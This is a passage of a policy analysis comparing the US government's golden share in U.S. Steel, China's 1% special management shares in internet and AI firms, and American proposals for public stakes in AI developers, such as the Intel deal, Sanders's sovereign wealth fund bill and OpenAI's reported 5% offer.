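The golden share also affected the union's 2026 contract negotiations. The union had opposed the share, but labour experts interviewed for Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) thought it could help. Workers began the talks with some protection against plant closures and jobs moving abroad, which they would otherwise have had to bargain for. They could also press Cleveland-Cliffs, which was negotiating with the same union, to match those terms.

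The golden share does not stop U.S. Steel from moving work to its non-union plants in the United States, which was one of the union's main fears about the sale. The share may also have made the company more cautious about wages and health benefits, because it now needs permission to cut other costs if business worsens. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, called the share "a wild card" under a president who does not define himself by support for unions.

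In November, the United Steelworkers and U.S. Steel reached a tentative agreement covering more than 10,000 workers at 13 sites, with $4.5 billion of investment in unionised plants (WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026)). In October, U.S. Steel had approved a new mill near Pittsburgh costing nearly $3 billion and started building a $1.9 billion iron plant in Arkansas.

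This spending is consistent with the promises of June 2025, but it is weak evidence that the golden share works, because Nippon had offered to spend at least $1 billion on the Pittsburgh-area mill in 2024, before anyone proposed a golden share. A better test would be a steel slump in which Nippon wanted to cancel a project and the government had to decide whether to allow it. Granite City remains the best-documented case in which the share changed a decision.

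### Promises the government can enforce

Companies often promise jobs and investment to get a purchase approved, then break those promises when business worsens. U.S. Steel cannot legally do this without the government's consent, and the government obtained this power without spending public money. Because the share pays no dividend, the government has no direct financial reason to favour U.S. Steel over its competitors, whereas it might have one to favour a company like Intel, in which it owns valuable stock. It does have a political reason to favour U.S. Steel, since Trump has taken credit for saving the company's jobs.

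*Did Trump effectively nationalize US Steel with his 'golden share'?* (Bauerle Danzman, 2025) describes the government's options for enforcement as relatively weak. The June order makes Nippon's ownership depend on continued compliance, but forcing Nippon to sell U.S. Steel would be an extreme response to a delayed investment, and it could harm the workers the agreement is meant to protect. Smaller penalties would be more credible than a forced sale.

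*Tools of Statecraft* argues that the golden share is more flexible than an ordinary national security agreement, which usually sets fixed rules. If demand for steel collapsed, U.S. Steel could explain why a plant had to close and ask for consent. The article also points out that Nippon accepted the terms voluntarily and could have abandoned the purchase, though its only other option was to continue a lawsuit it might lose.

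Taxpayers paid nothing, but the conditions could still be costly. Heifetz warns in *The Nippon-U.S. Steel Deal, a Golden Share, and Magic Beans* that foreign investors may stay away if the government "effectively doubles the purchase price". That exaggerates the cost to Nippon, because the promised investment equals about three-quarters of the purchase price and Nippon will own the mills it builds. However, Nippon may have to build mills it would not have chosen, or keep old ones open at a loss.

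### Personal power and vague standards

David McCall, the union's president at the time of the sale, said that Trump had "assumed a startling degree of personal power over a corporation" (Newsio, 2025). Heifetz thinks the president's direct role makes little practical difference because CFIUS reports to the president anyway. He is probably right that the president would win a disagreement inside the government. But agency officials usually have to consult one another and write down their reasons for a decision, and a president acting alone can skip both steps.

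More seriously, the charter lists the decisions that require consent but gives no grounds for refusing it and sets no deadline for an answer. Ministers using the Belgian golden shares, by contrast, had to meet a deadline and give reasons. A court could decide whether closing a particular plant requires consent, but the charter gives it no standard for judging whether a refusal is reasonable. The flexibility that *Tools of Statecraft* praises therefore mostly benefits the government. An official could, for instance, make consent to one closure depend on an unrelated favour.

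Critics also object that the agreement treats ordinary economic aims as matters of national security. Heifetz notes that CFIUS often requires American managers, domestic production capacity and a veto over moving facilities abroad, but he sees no security value in protecting salaries or stopping the headquarters from moving to another American city. He also doubts that the deal posed any risk, since Japan is a close ally and the defence industry does not rely on U.S. Steel.

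*Tools of Statecraft* replies that many of the terms resemble those in earlier agreements, and that the law lets presidents decide which factors matter to national security. The resemblance holds for Heifetz's first group of terms but not his second. Presidential discretion probably makes the conditions legal, but it does not make them good security policy. The minimum price is especially hard to justify on security grounds, because it mainly protects other steelmakers from competition and could make steel more expensive for American manufacturers.

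### What would carry over to an AI developer

The wording of these terms would be easy to adapt for an AI developer. U.S. Steel was a Delaware corporation when it adopted them, and Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are also incorporated there. The developer's charter could list decisions such as selling the company, moving its headquarters abroad or transferring the weights of its best models to a foreign buyer. It could make those actions void without the government's consent, set different expiry dates for different items and protect the list from amendment.

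A veto might suit some AI decisions better than it suits decisions about steel. The government can stop U.S. Steel from closing a plant, but that veto cannot make the company run the plant well. If the government vetoed the release of a dangerous AI model, the developer would only have to keep the model off the market.

However, officials would find it much harder to know when to act with an AI developer. Hundreds of workers learned about the Granite City plan two months before it was due to take effect, whereas an AI developer can start using a new model internally without any outsider noticing. Its charter would therefore need to require it to notify the government. One government director would be a poor substitute for this requirement, especially if the board did not discuss the decision.

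American Action Forum points out that if the government appointed directors at several competing developers, they would all represent the same government even if they were different people. It fears that they would coordinate the whole industry and slow innovation, which the American ban on competitors sharing directors is meant to prevent. Officials who wanted a common safety rule might welcome some coordination, but they could achieve it more openly by publishing the rule.

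The government's bargaining power depended on Nippon being foreign. An American buyer would have needed antitrust approval but not permission from CFIUS. An AI developer that raised money from foreigners might sometimes need that permission too, because since 2018 CFIUS has been able to review some minority investments in companies with critical technology if the investor gets a board seat, a board observer or access to technical secrets. A developer could usually avoid review by offering foreign investors shares without those rights, or by raising the money at home. The government would then need the company's agreement or a different legal power to get a golden share.

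The sale also made it easier to decide who would bear any financial loss from the vetoes. U.S. Steel's old shareholders received $55 a share in cash, so the vetoes could no longer reduce the value of their investment. Nippon knew the terms before it paid and became the only owner of the ordinary shares. At an AI developer, existing investors would have to accept new limits on their property without being bought out. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation hold special shares that let them choose most or all of the directors, so they could also resist the change through the board.

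## China's one percent stakes in internet and AI companies

The Chinese state has used small shareholdings mainly to control what large internet companies publish, whereas the US government used its share in U.S. Steel to protect plants and jobs. A state-backed fund buys about 1% of an important subsidiary and receives a seat on its board, usually with some power over content. Chinese officials call these holdings "special management shares". They work much like golden shares, because they carry rights far beyond a 1% vote.

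Several of these internet companies now build leading AI models. But the publicly known special rights apply to news, video and social media, and the state's recent purchases of shares in AI developers look mostly like ordinary investments.

### From media reform to internet control

The idea appeared in a reform programme that China's leader, Xi Jinping, issued in 2013. The state would give up its majority ownership of media companies to private investors but keep a small special stake to retain some control. The official purpose was to reduce the state's role in business. Sayari (2026), a company that sells data on corporate ownership, thinks that Xi probably did not intend to limit the power of private companies, and that the shares became an important tool of control only after Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had grown very large and gathered huge amounts of data.

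Officials then applied the idea to companies the state had never owned. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state groups to demand at least a 1% stake, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a Financial Times investigation that NZ Herald republished in January 2023. Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* adds that in 2017 the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), ordered all online news providers to adopt the system.

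The state usually buys into a subsidiary because of how Chinese internet companies raise money abroad. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of internet content businesses, so foreign investors in the social media company Weibo own shares in a Cayman Islands holding company, which controls the Chinese operating companies through contracts. In its 2025 annual report, Weibo attributes 85.9% of its revenue to these Chinese companies and their subsidiaries. By taking a 1% stake in one of them, the state becomes a shareholder in a business the group depends on, while the foreign investors keep their shares in the holding company.

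### ByteDance's Beijing subsidiary

On 30 April 2021, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sold 1% of its subsidiary Beijing ByteDance Technology to a company with three state owners. BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board* (2021) identifies them as the CAC-controlled China Internet Investment Fund, the state broadcaster China Media Group, and the Beijing city government's investment arm. ByteDance had negotiated for the state to invest in this subsidiary rather than in the holding company, which also owns the overseas businesses.

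State investors paid 2 million yuan, or about $309,000, for 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary, according to public company records cited in Nikkei Asia's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. The subsidiary was raising its registered capital, the amount its owners formally commit to pay in, from 10 million yuan to 200 million, and the investors paid 1% of the new total. The price had little to do with the value of the business, as ByteDance was then China's most valuable technology start-up.

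In return, the state investors could nominate one of the subsidiary's three directors. They chose Wu Shugang, a Communist Party official who had run the CAC division that supervises online commentary. The evidence for Wu's powers is press reporting, based on company documents that the Financial Times saw:

- Wu could vote on the subsidiary's strategy, investment plans, mergers and use of profits, and on the appointment and pay of the top three executives.
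- Nobody could appoint or dismiss the editor-in-chief, who is responsible for censorship, without Wu's approval.
- Wu could chair a "content safety committee" or choose its chair.
- The board had to meet at least every quarter, and whenever Wu proposed a meeting.

The other two directors could outvote Wu on some matters. The Financial Times says Wu had the right to appoint the editor-in-chief, but the bylaw it quotes only let Wu reject any candidate, not install one whom the others opposed. The content committee probably mattered more from day to day, since its chair could deal with what the news app Toutiao and the video app Douyin showed their users.

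In a 2021 statement to the South China Morning Post, ByteDance said the subsidiary "relates to some of ByteDance's China-market video and information platforms" and held some of the licences they needed. It later said the subsidiary had "no ownership, visibility or input into ByteDance's global operations". In 2022 ByteDance renamed the subsidiary Douyin Information Service. Two people briefed on the change described it as an effort to distance Wu from the company's global products.

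At a congressional hearing in March 2023, the Republican Dan Crenshaw told TikTok's chief executive that the Chinese government held golden shares in ByteDance itself, as The Wire China (2023) reported. Crenshaw was wrong, because the state had bought into a Chinese subsidiary, and a director of that subsidiary legally has no vote on TikTok. But this distinction doesn't settle the wider concern that a group earning much of its money in China could face official pressure over its foreign business even if no official sat on any of its boards.

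### Weibo, Alibaba and Tencent

Weibo told American regulators in a filing that a state-backed investor had bought into its Chinese operating company, Beijing Weimeng, in April 2020 and could appoint one of its three directors, according to NDTV. Weibo's annual report for 2025 still lists the investor with a 1% stake. Four employees of Weibo or its parent, Sina, hold the other 99%.

The CAC's fund bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary, Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology, on 4 January 2023. Business records confirm the purchase and the appointment of a new director, Zhou Mo, who has the same name as a mid-level CAC official. Two people involved told the Financial Times that the aim was tighter control over content at the video service Youku and the web browser UCWeb. The exact rights attached to the stake were unclear.

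At that time, Tencent was still discussing a similar stake in one of its main Chinese subsidiaries. It wanted the buyer to be a state body from its home city, Shenzhen, instead of the CAC's fund in Beijing. The video company Bilibili was pressing for a Shanghai investor. Beijing's public broadcaster had taken the state's 1% stake in Kuaishou's main Chinese company. Companies evidently had some influence over which part of the state they dealt with. They may have expected a local authority, which benefits from their jobs and taxes, to be a more sympathetic shareholder than the national censor.

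### Do these rights cover AI models?

ByteDance develops the Doubao models, Alibaba develops Qwen, and Tencent develops Hunyuan. None of the special rights described above refers to training or releasing a model.

At ByteDance, the state-appointed director has a formal say over AI models only if they belong to the subsidiary on whose board Wu sat. The director can then vote on the budget for the models, though the other two directors might prevail. ByteDance's statements connect that subsidiary only with video and information services. The power over content could still matter whichever subsidiary develops the models, because a chatbot built into Douyin produces content for Douyin's users.

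The Alibaba stake seems further from AI development. The people who explained its purpose mentioned Youku and UCWeb, whereas Alibaba developed Qwen in its cloud computing business. The public evidence therefore shows that the state has special rights in companies that distribute content, but not that those rights extend to any team training a frontier model.

### State money in DeepSeek and other AI developers

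State money is almost everywhere in Chinese start-ups, so a state shareholder is not a sign of special control. In 2025, state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital commitments that one data provider tracked in China's private-equity market, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026).

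Even the CAC's fund often invests like an ordinary venture capitalist. In October 2026, the Chinese trade account 战投观察 counted at least 36 AI companies among the fund's 100 investments. Six of them develop large models, but these do not include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu or MiniMax. In 2018, the fund led a 600 million yuan investment in one of these six, the speech-technology company Unisound, which went public in Hong Kong in 2025.

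A newer state fund, the National AI Industry Investment Fund, has bought stakes in several better-known developers. The industry and finance ministries set it up in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, nearly all from the state's semiconductor fund. It can invest only in AI. Officials have never published a list of its investments, so 战投观察 compiled one from company records and press reports.

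The clearest evidence about the fund's terms comes from its investment in Kling, a Kuaishou subsidiary that makes video-generating models. The fund agreed to pay 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14% of Kling, according to a Kuaishou filing summarised in TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026). It also received redemption rights, which entitle an investor to sell its shares back in agreed circumstances. These rights were not exclusive to the state, as a private investor, CP Robot, received them in the same deal.

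The fund paid about 600 times as much for each percent of Kling as the state investors had paid for their 1 percent of ByteDance's subsidiary. The businesses are very different, but such a high price suggests that the fund was buying a share of future profits. The state paid a token amount for its stake in the ByteDance subsidiary and got a director with special powers.

**DeepSeek.** The founder, Liang Wenfeng, has kept an unusually firm hold on DeepSeek while taking state money. In the company's first outside fundraising, in June 2026, Liang put in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan, according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Some observers had expected the state's semiconductor fund to lead the round instead. Investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang managed, according to The Business Times'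 *China's DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026).

The national AI fund seems to have been an exception. Company records cited in 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) show that the fund owned 0.28% of DeepSeek directly, while the investors' partnership owned 8.52%. A direct stake normally carries votes, but the fund's stake is far too small to block anything. If the fund bought no more shares, the second fundraising reduced its stake to about 0.23%.

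That second round, completed in the autumn, raised about 105.5 billion yuan. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* noted that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. They include the state-owned telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom, which invested through another partnership. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* puts that partnership's stake in DeepSeek at 17.3%. China Mobile contributed about 7.7% of the partnership's money and China Telecom about 2.9%, so they indirectly hold roughly 1.3% and 0.5% of DeepSeek.

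*DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports that Liang owns 99% of the company that manages this partnership. A managing partner normally votes the partnership's shares, so the telephone companies that invested through it probably have no votes of their own in DeepSeek. People close to the deal told 杨 that DeepSeek rejected nearly every request for different terms and gave investors little information. One state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through such a structure.

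These terms make it unlikely that state shareholders run DeepSeek, but they do not rule out a private agreement with the government. DeepSeek has no routine duty to disclose its affairs, and AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) notes that filings by companies that invested indirectly do not specify what rights the shares carry. DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai, and its prospectus should give more detail.

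**Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax.** The national AI fund led a Moonshot fundraising of more than $3.5 billion, according to 战投观察, but the terms of the deal are not public. Chen names Zhipu among the companies with state investors. MiniMax's best-known backers are private companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. Zhipu and MiniMax both trade in Hong Kong, where the stock exchange generally requires special rights for early investors to end when a company lists. That rule would not prevent a special stake in a Chinese subsidiary. Weibo and Kuaishou also trade in Hong Kong, and both have a subsidiary with such a stake.

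| State holding | What the state is known to have received | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of ByteDance's Beijing subsidiary | One of three directors, approval of the editor-in-chief, and control over who chairs the content committee | Company records for the stake; press reports on internal documents for the rights |
| 1% of Weibo's Beijing Weimeng | One of three directors | Company filings |
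| 1% of Alibaba's Guangzhou Lujiao | A new director; other rights unclear | Company records and press reports |
| About 1.14% of Kling | Redemption rights, which a private investor also received | Company filing |
| 0.28% of DeepSeek, before the second round | No special rights made public | Company records |
| A stake in Moonshot of unknown size | No special rights made public | Trade press |

### Did the board seats change anything?

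The Chinese state could control internet companies before it bought these shares. In April 2018, three years before Wu joined the board, regulators ordered ByteDance to close a popular joke-sharing app. ByteDance obeyed, and its founder apologised publicly and promised to hire thousands more people to review content. Internet companies also need licences to operate, and many have internal Communist Party committees.

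A board seat could still give officials earlier warning of a company's plans and, at ByteDance, the chance to reject an editor before they start work. But the boards meet in private, and no published case shows a state-appointed director changing a decision that regulators could not have changed themselves. So far, the seats seem more like a formal and convenient way to use control the government already has than a source of new control. A government without China's other powers over the internet would probably gain much less from a similar stake.

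Some foreign accounts oversimplify the link between the shares and censorship. *China's crackdown on Big Tech*, by Datenna, another seller of corporate data, presents Weibo as a case in which golden shares followed strict content rules in 2021. Weibo's filings date the investment to April 2020 and record it as a stake in Beijing Weimeng, whereas Datenna names a different company, Beijing Weimeng Chuangke.

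Share prices are a poor guide to the effects of these stakes. ByteDance has no listed shares, and although Weibo does, the press drew attention to its state investor in August 2021, when Chinese regulators were also opening competition investigations and cancelling technology deals. It is hard to separate investors' reaction to the 1% stake from their reaction to the rest of the crackdown. Comparing companies with and without such stakes would also be misleading, because the state chose large platforms that it already wanted to control.

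The state has other tools for influencing AI developers. The Cairo Review lists model registration, data rules, security reviews, government purchasing, the allocation of computing power and Communist Party channels. It argues that Beijing has little need to seize a developer while these tools work, and that heavy interference could drive away the researchers and slow the experiments that make private developers useful. The generous terms that Liang obtained at DeepSeek are consistent with that caution.

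The Cairo Review expects Beijing to become stricter if an indispensable developer resists official guidance, if a model causes a serious security or political incident, or if a military crisis begins. Even then, it expects Beijing to tighten licensing, require government access to models and strengthen the party's presence inside the company before any formal nationalisation.

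## Proposals for public shares in American AI developers

The main aim of American proposals for public shares in AI developers is usually financial, whereas China took its 1% stakes mainly for control. Some of the proposals would also give the public votes, directors or a veto. The closest American precedent for a stake that leaves a company's managers in charge is the US government's holding in the chipmaker Intel.

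### The government's stake in Intel

Intel agreed in August 2025 to give the US government 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, in return for $8.9 billion that the government had already awarded it. About $5.7 billion of this was grants not yet paid out under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. The other $3.2 billion came from a programme to make secure chips for the military. The government received no board seat and no special right to information.

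According to Intel's filing on the agreement, the Commerce Department must vote its shares for the board's candidates and proposals and against any that the board does not recommend. The department can vote freely on anything that would breach the agreement, make it much harder for Intel to comply, or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. Officials could interpret that last exception very broadly.

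These terms strengthen Intel's managers in ordinary disputes. An investor who wants to replace the board starts with about a tenth of the votes against them, and Intel warned its other shareholders that their influence would shrink.

The agreement also discourages Intel from selling control of its chip-manufacturing business, although the government has no explicit veto over such a sale. If Intel's stake in that business falls below 51% within five years, the government can buy about 240 million more Intel shares at $20 each. Intel sold new shares at $95 in August 2026, according to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). At that price, the government's purchase would cost the other shareholders roughly $18 billion.

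At $95 a share, the government's original holding would be worth about $41 billion once Intel had released all the shares, some of which were due only as military payments arrived. Taxpayers have therefore done well so far, but one successful investment is little evidence that the next will succeed.

The limits on the government's votes may not last, because the Commerce Department can amend the agreement on its own to comply with new federal law. The limits also do not restrict what officials do outside shareholders' meetings. President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign two weeks before the deal, when the government owned no shares in the company.

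### Senator Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own far more of the AI industry and to vote its shares. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on 18 June 2026, would make AI companies pay a tax in newly issued shares until the government held half of each company.

The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or "AI services". The last term covers developing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that officials would adjust every year. The bill would reach chipmakers and data-centre operators as well as frontier AI developers. A company's liability would jump from nothing to half its stock once its receipts from these activities passed $200 million.

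Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to separate the AI part. The separated company could not have a shareholder engaged in any other business, or share directors with an organisation outside AI. Read literally, these rules would force Microsoft to give up its stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google to give up theirs in Anthropic. They would also end the overlap between the boards of OpenAI and its foundation.

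A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the shares and cast the votes. The president would choose its seven members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, subject to Senate confirmation. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members could not own shares in a covered company or have worked for one in the previous two years, and they could not join one for five years after leaving the commission. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but the bill does not rank these goals.

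The commission would also place as many representatives on each company's board as its shares entitled it to. These directors could pursue the five goals even if this hurt the company financially, and shareholders could not sue them for it. The bill directly addresses the problem of divided loyalty that government-appointed bank directors face.

Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average market value, less its running costs. The money would go to direct payments and to services such as health care, education and housing. Congress could not use it to rescue a failing AI company. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that the fund could initially pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year.

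The source of that cash is unclear. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, and if it came from dividends, the companies would have to pay their private shareholders the same amount, for a total of $700 billion a year. Companies that needed their cash for chips and research could not pay at that rate. The commission could sell shares instead, but the public would then own less than half.

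### How 100 shares become 200

Under the bill, a company with 100 shares, all privately held, would have to issue 100 new shares to the government, giving it half of the 200 total. Existing shares don't count toward the government's half, and issuing only 50 new ones would give it 50 out of 150, or a third. The original shareholders would keep all their shares, but their part of the company would fall from 100% to 50%.

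| Event | Government's shares | All shares | Government's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| The company issues 100 shares to the government | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| It issues 10 shares to employees and must match them | 110 | 220 | 50% |
| It then buys back 20 shares from private investors | 110 | 200 | 55% |

Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the company would owe more shares whenever it issued stock to investors or staff. Paying engineers in shares would dilute the existing private owners twice as much as before. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* describes the government's stake as permanently fixed at 50%, but the stake could rise after a buyback because the bill does not make the government return shares (see the last row of the table).

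With exactly half the votes, the government could block any merger or charter change that needed a majority of all the shares, but it could not pass one alone. It would have more power over board elections. In a contested election at an American company, the candidates with the most votes usually win, so the government would fill every open seat if even one private shareholder failed to vote, which could easily happen at a company with thousands of small investors.

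Companies with special classes of stock would face a different problem, because the government would receive half of each class. At Anthropic, it would presumably get as many Class T shares as the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the two would have to agree on the directors that the trust now elects. The same would apply to the OpenAI Foundation's Class N stock. The bill is meant to strengthen public control, but it could deadlock the elections in which the trust and the foundation now choose directors on the public's behalf.

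### Voluntary stakes and the 5% offer

According to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, Sam Altman first suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025, long before Sanders raised the idea, and raised it again with senior officials in the spring of 2026. In April 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman later discussed with Sanders how their plans overlapped.

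Trump was receptive, telling reporters on 5 June 2026 that "pieces could be given to the American public" and that the public would become a partner of the companies. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that he also said he had spoken to all of them. In the version under discussion, companies would donate the shares, and the returns might go to households as dividends.

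At the start of July, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company, the first figure to emerge. Moon (2026) reported for the technology site Engadget that Altman's idea was for other leading developers to do the same. *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington* (Wang, 2026) described the offer as an attempt to ease political pressure over dangerous models and who profits from AI.

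An unnamed source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had never discussed a government stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Trump's remark, unless his conversation with Anthropic was about something vaguer. The company does not oppose the principle, since it has proposed national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI.

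A 5% stake would bring households very little money. Five percent of OpenAI was worth roughly $40 billion in September 2026, judging by the value of the OpenAI Foundation's holding. If a fund paid out 5% of that each year, every American would get about $6. Even if every company covered by Sanders's bill gave a 5% stake, the annual payment would be around $100 per person, based on his estimate of the companies' value.

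Ordinary shares would not give the government much say either, because the foundation appoints OpenAI's directors through its Class N stock. *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (Beecher Local, 2026) quotes Sanders dismissing offers to donate shares as giving back "5% of our profits". Shares are worth more than a cut of current profits because they also carry a claim on the company's future growth, but he was right that a small donation would not change who controls the company.

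By December 2026 neither OpenAI nor the administration had announced a deal. The White House accord that OpenAI signed in September covers safety checks, not ownership. The sovereign wealth fund that Trump ordered officials to plan in February 2025 still did not exist in the summer of 2026, so there was no obvious place to put the shares. Sanders's bill had gone to the Senate Finance Committee with no cosponsors, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026). Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

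### A veto held by a public trust

Sanders wants the government to be able to block harmful decisions. A single golden share could let it veto any decision listed in the share's terms, without holding half of the company's shares. In 2023, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues suggested that a trust governed by representatives of the public could hold such a share in an AI company.

| Arrangement | Public's share of the value | Votes and directors | What the public could block |
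|---|---|---|---|
| Intel stake | 9.9% at the start | Votes mostly tied to the board's advice; no director | Almost nothing |
| OpenAI's reported offer | 5% | No terms made public | Probably nothing |
| Sanders's bill | 50% | Full votes; as many directors as the shares can elect | Anything that needs a majority of all votes, and more if its directors control the board |
| Golden share held by a public trust | None | No ordinary votes needed | Only the listed decisions |

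A trust would make the veto somewhat more independent of the president, who personally controls the government's golden share in U.S. Steel. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the trust would also have no profits to protect.

The hardest part would be choosing the representatives. If ministers appointed them, the government might end up controlling the trust. If the representatives chose their own successors, the public would have no way to remove them. Legislators could borrow the membership rules of Sanders's commission, which include lists from Congress, a limit on party members and a ban on owning AI shares. They could also draw some representatives by lot from the public, though people without technical training would need expert advisers.

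As with the Belgian golden shares, the trust's veto would need to apply to a specific list of decisions, such as dangerous releases and sales of model weights to foreign buyers. The trustees would also need regular reports from evaluators inside the company.

The trust could refuse a release until the developer had improved its monitoring, but it could not order the developer to spend more on monitoring a model used only inside the company. Sanders's directors could order that spending if they had a majority on the board.

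### Who deserves the gains

Sanders argues in his opinion article *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so humanity should share in the wealth. He also asserts in his bill that companies took the work of writers, artists and programmers without permission or payment. Taxing shares instead of profits also has a practical attraction, because a company that spends everything it earns on new data centres owes little profit tax, even while its owners become very rich.

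Sanders cites the Alaska Permanent Fund, which has used the state's oil revenue to pay residents a dividend for decades. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). This is a strong objection to the comparison but a weaker one to taxation, since governments routinely tax things they have never owned.

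The claim about collective knowledge is also a poor match for the range of companies the bill covers. It applies best to companies that train models on other people's work, yet the tax would also take half of a business that makes robots or cooling equipment for data centres. If the main wrong is unpaid use of books and art, paying their creators would be a more direct remedy.

Sanders's office adds that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The government would lose no investment, because it would have paid nothing for its shares. But households that had come to rely on an annual payment would lose income if it fell. Alaska's dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023, according to the bill's findings.

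### Democratic control and political control

Sanders's larger aim is to take decisions about AI away from "fewer than a dozen Big Tech oligarchs". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, fears that government control would be worse. He thinks public ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way and let officials use AI to rewrite history, watch citizens and enforce approved opinions. But he understands why the bill is popular, and blames AI executives for talking up the dangers of their technology without explaining its benefits. He joked that he could almost support the plan as a "stupidity tax".

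R Street raises a related concern, that a government with influence over an AI company could shape what people read and believe. State investment in Concorde or a broadband network could waste public money, but it could not give the government a way to tell millions of users what to think about an election. The danger is realistic, since the state-appointed director at ByteDance's Beijing subsidiary could reject any candidate for editor-in-chief.

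The bill offers some protection by requiring the commission to publish all its votes at least quarterly and allowing the president to dismiss its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. However, the limit on dismissal may not hold after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*. A president who could remove commissioners at will would have great influence over half the votes in every large American AI company, although the Senate would still have to approve replacements.

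Sacks's argument is weaker against a narrow golden share. A trust that could block only dangerous releases and foreign sales would have no power over a chatbot's political answers, provided the drafters kept "content" and "national interest" out of its veto powers. Refusing all public ownership would also not keep politics out of AI companies, since the administration labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk without owning any of it.

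### Owner and regulator at once

DeHaven also objects that the federal government could not stay neutral toward AI companies if it owned even a small passive stake in them, because it buys from them, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them.

A 5% stake would involve small sums by federal standards. If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the government's shares would lose about $4 billion, and the officials who decided on the delay would lose no money of their own. Under Sanders's bill, the loss would be ten times as large and would reduce payments to voters. A president facing an election might worry much more about those payments than about the Treasury's losses.

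Owning shares in a few chosen developers would give officials a reason to favor them over their rivals. Defenders of public stakes can reply that the government already has a financial interest in every profitable company, because it takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, and it still fines and prosecutes companies. But the tax applies to all companies at the same rate, so it gives officials little reason to prefer one over another.

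Putting the shares in a separate fund would help, as would barring the people who decide on releases from receiving reports on the fund's performance. But those people and the fund's managers would still answer to elected politicians who wanted the fund to grow. Sanders's commission would combine the two roles, so its members would have to protect both public safety and the companies' solvency.

The conflict may be part of the attraction for companies. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. If donating a 5% stake made the government slower to delay a valuable model, or more willing to rescue its developer, it could be inexpensive insurance. Sanders's ban on using the fund for bailouts partly addresses this concern. Any law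 accepting donated shares should include a similar ban, though Congress could still find money for a rescue elsewhere.

### Favouritism and common ownership

The American Action Forum expects public stakes to distort competition even if officials never give the companies orders. A business choosing an AI supplier might ask which developer the White House favours instead of which has the best product. Developers with a government director on their boards could lobby that director for rules that keep out new competitors, and might get an advantage in bidding for public contracts.

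Taking the same stake in every leading developer, as Altman reportedly proposed, would reduce favouritism among them but would not protect a start-up in which the government had no shares. Sanders's bill would instead favour small companies, which would escape the tax until their receipts passed $200 million. That might help them compete, but it would also encourage them to stay small or sell themselves before reaching the threshold.

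The bill would forbid the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate competitors, to prevent the industry-wide coordination that American Action Forum fears. The group doubts that anyone could enforce this when every government director would have the same goals. Publishing the votes would expose some coordination, but a director can influence a board for years without casting an unusual vote.

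American Action Forum also criticises the immunity for directors who put public goals before profit. Those directors could hardly do their job without immunity, but it would let the board lawfully act against the interests of the private investors who would own half the company. Investors would therefore pay less for their shares, which would also reduce the value of the public's half.

### R Street's historical cases

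R Street argues that governments reliably intervene in companies even when they hold only a minority stake, and that this leads to stagnation and cronyism. Its main examples are Renault, Deutsche Telekom and Airbus.

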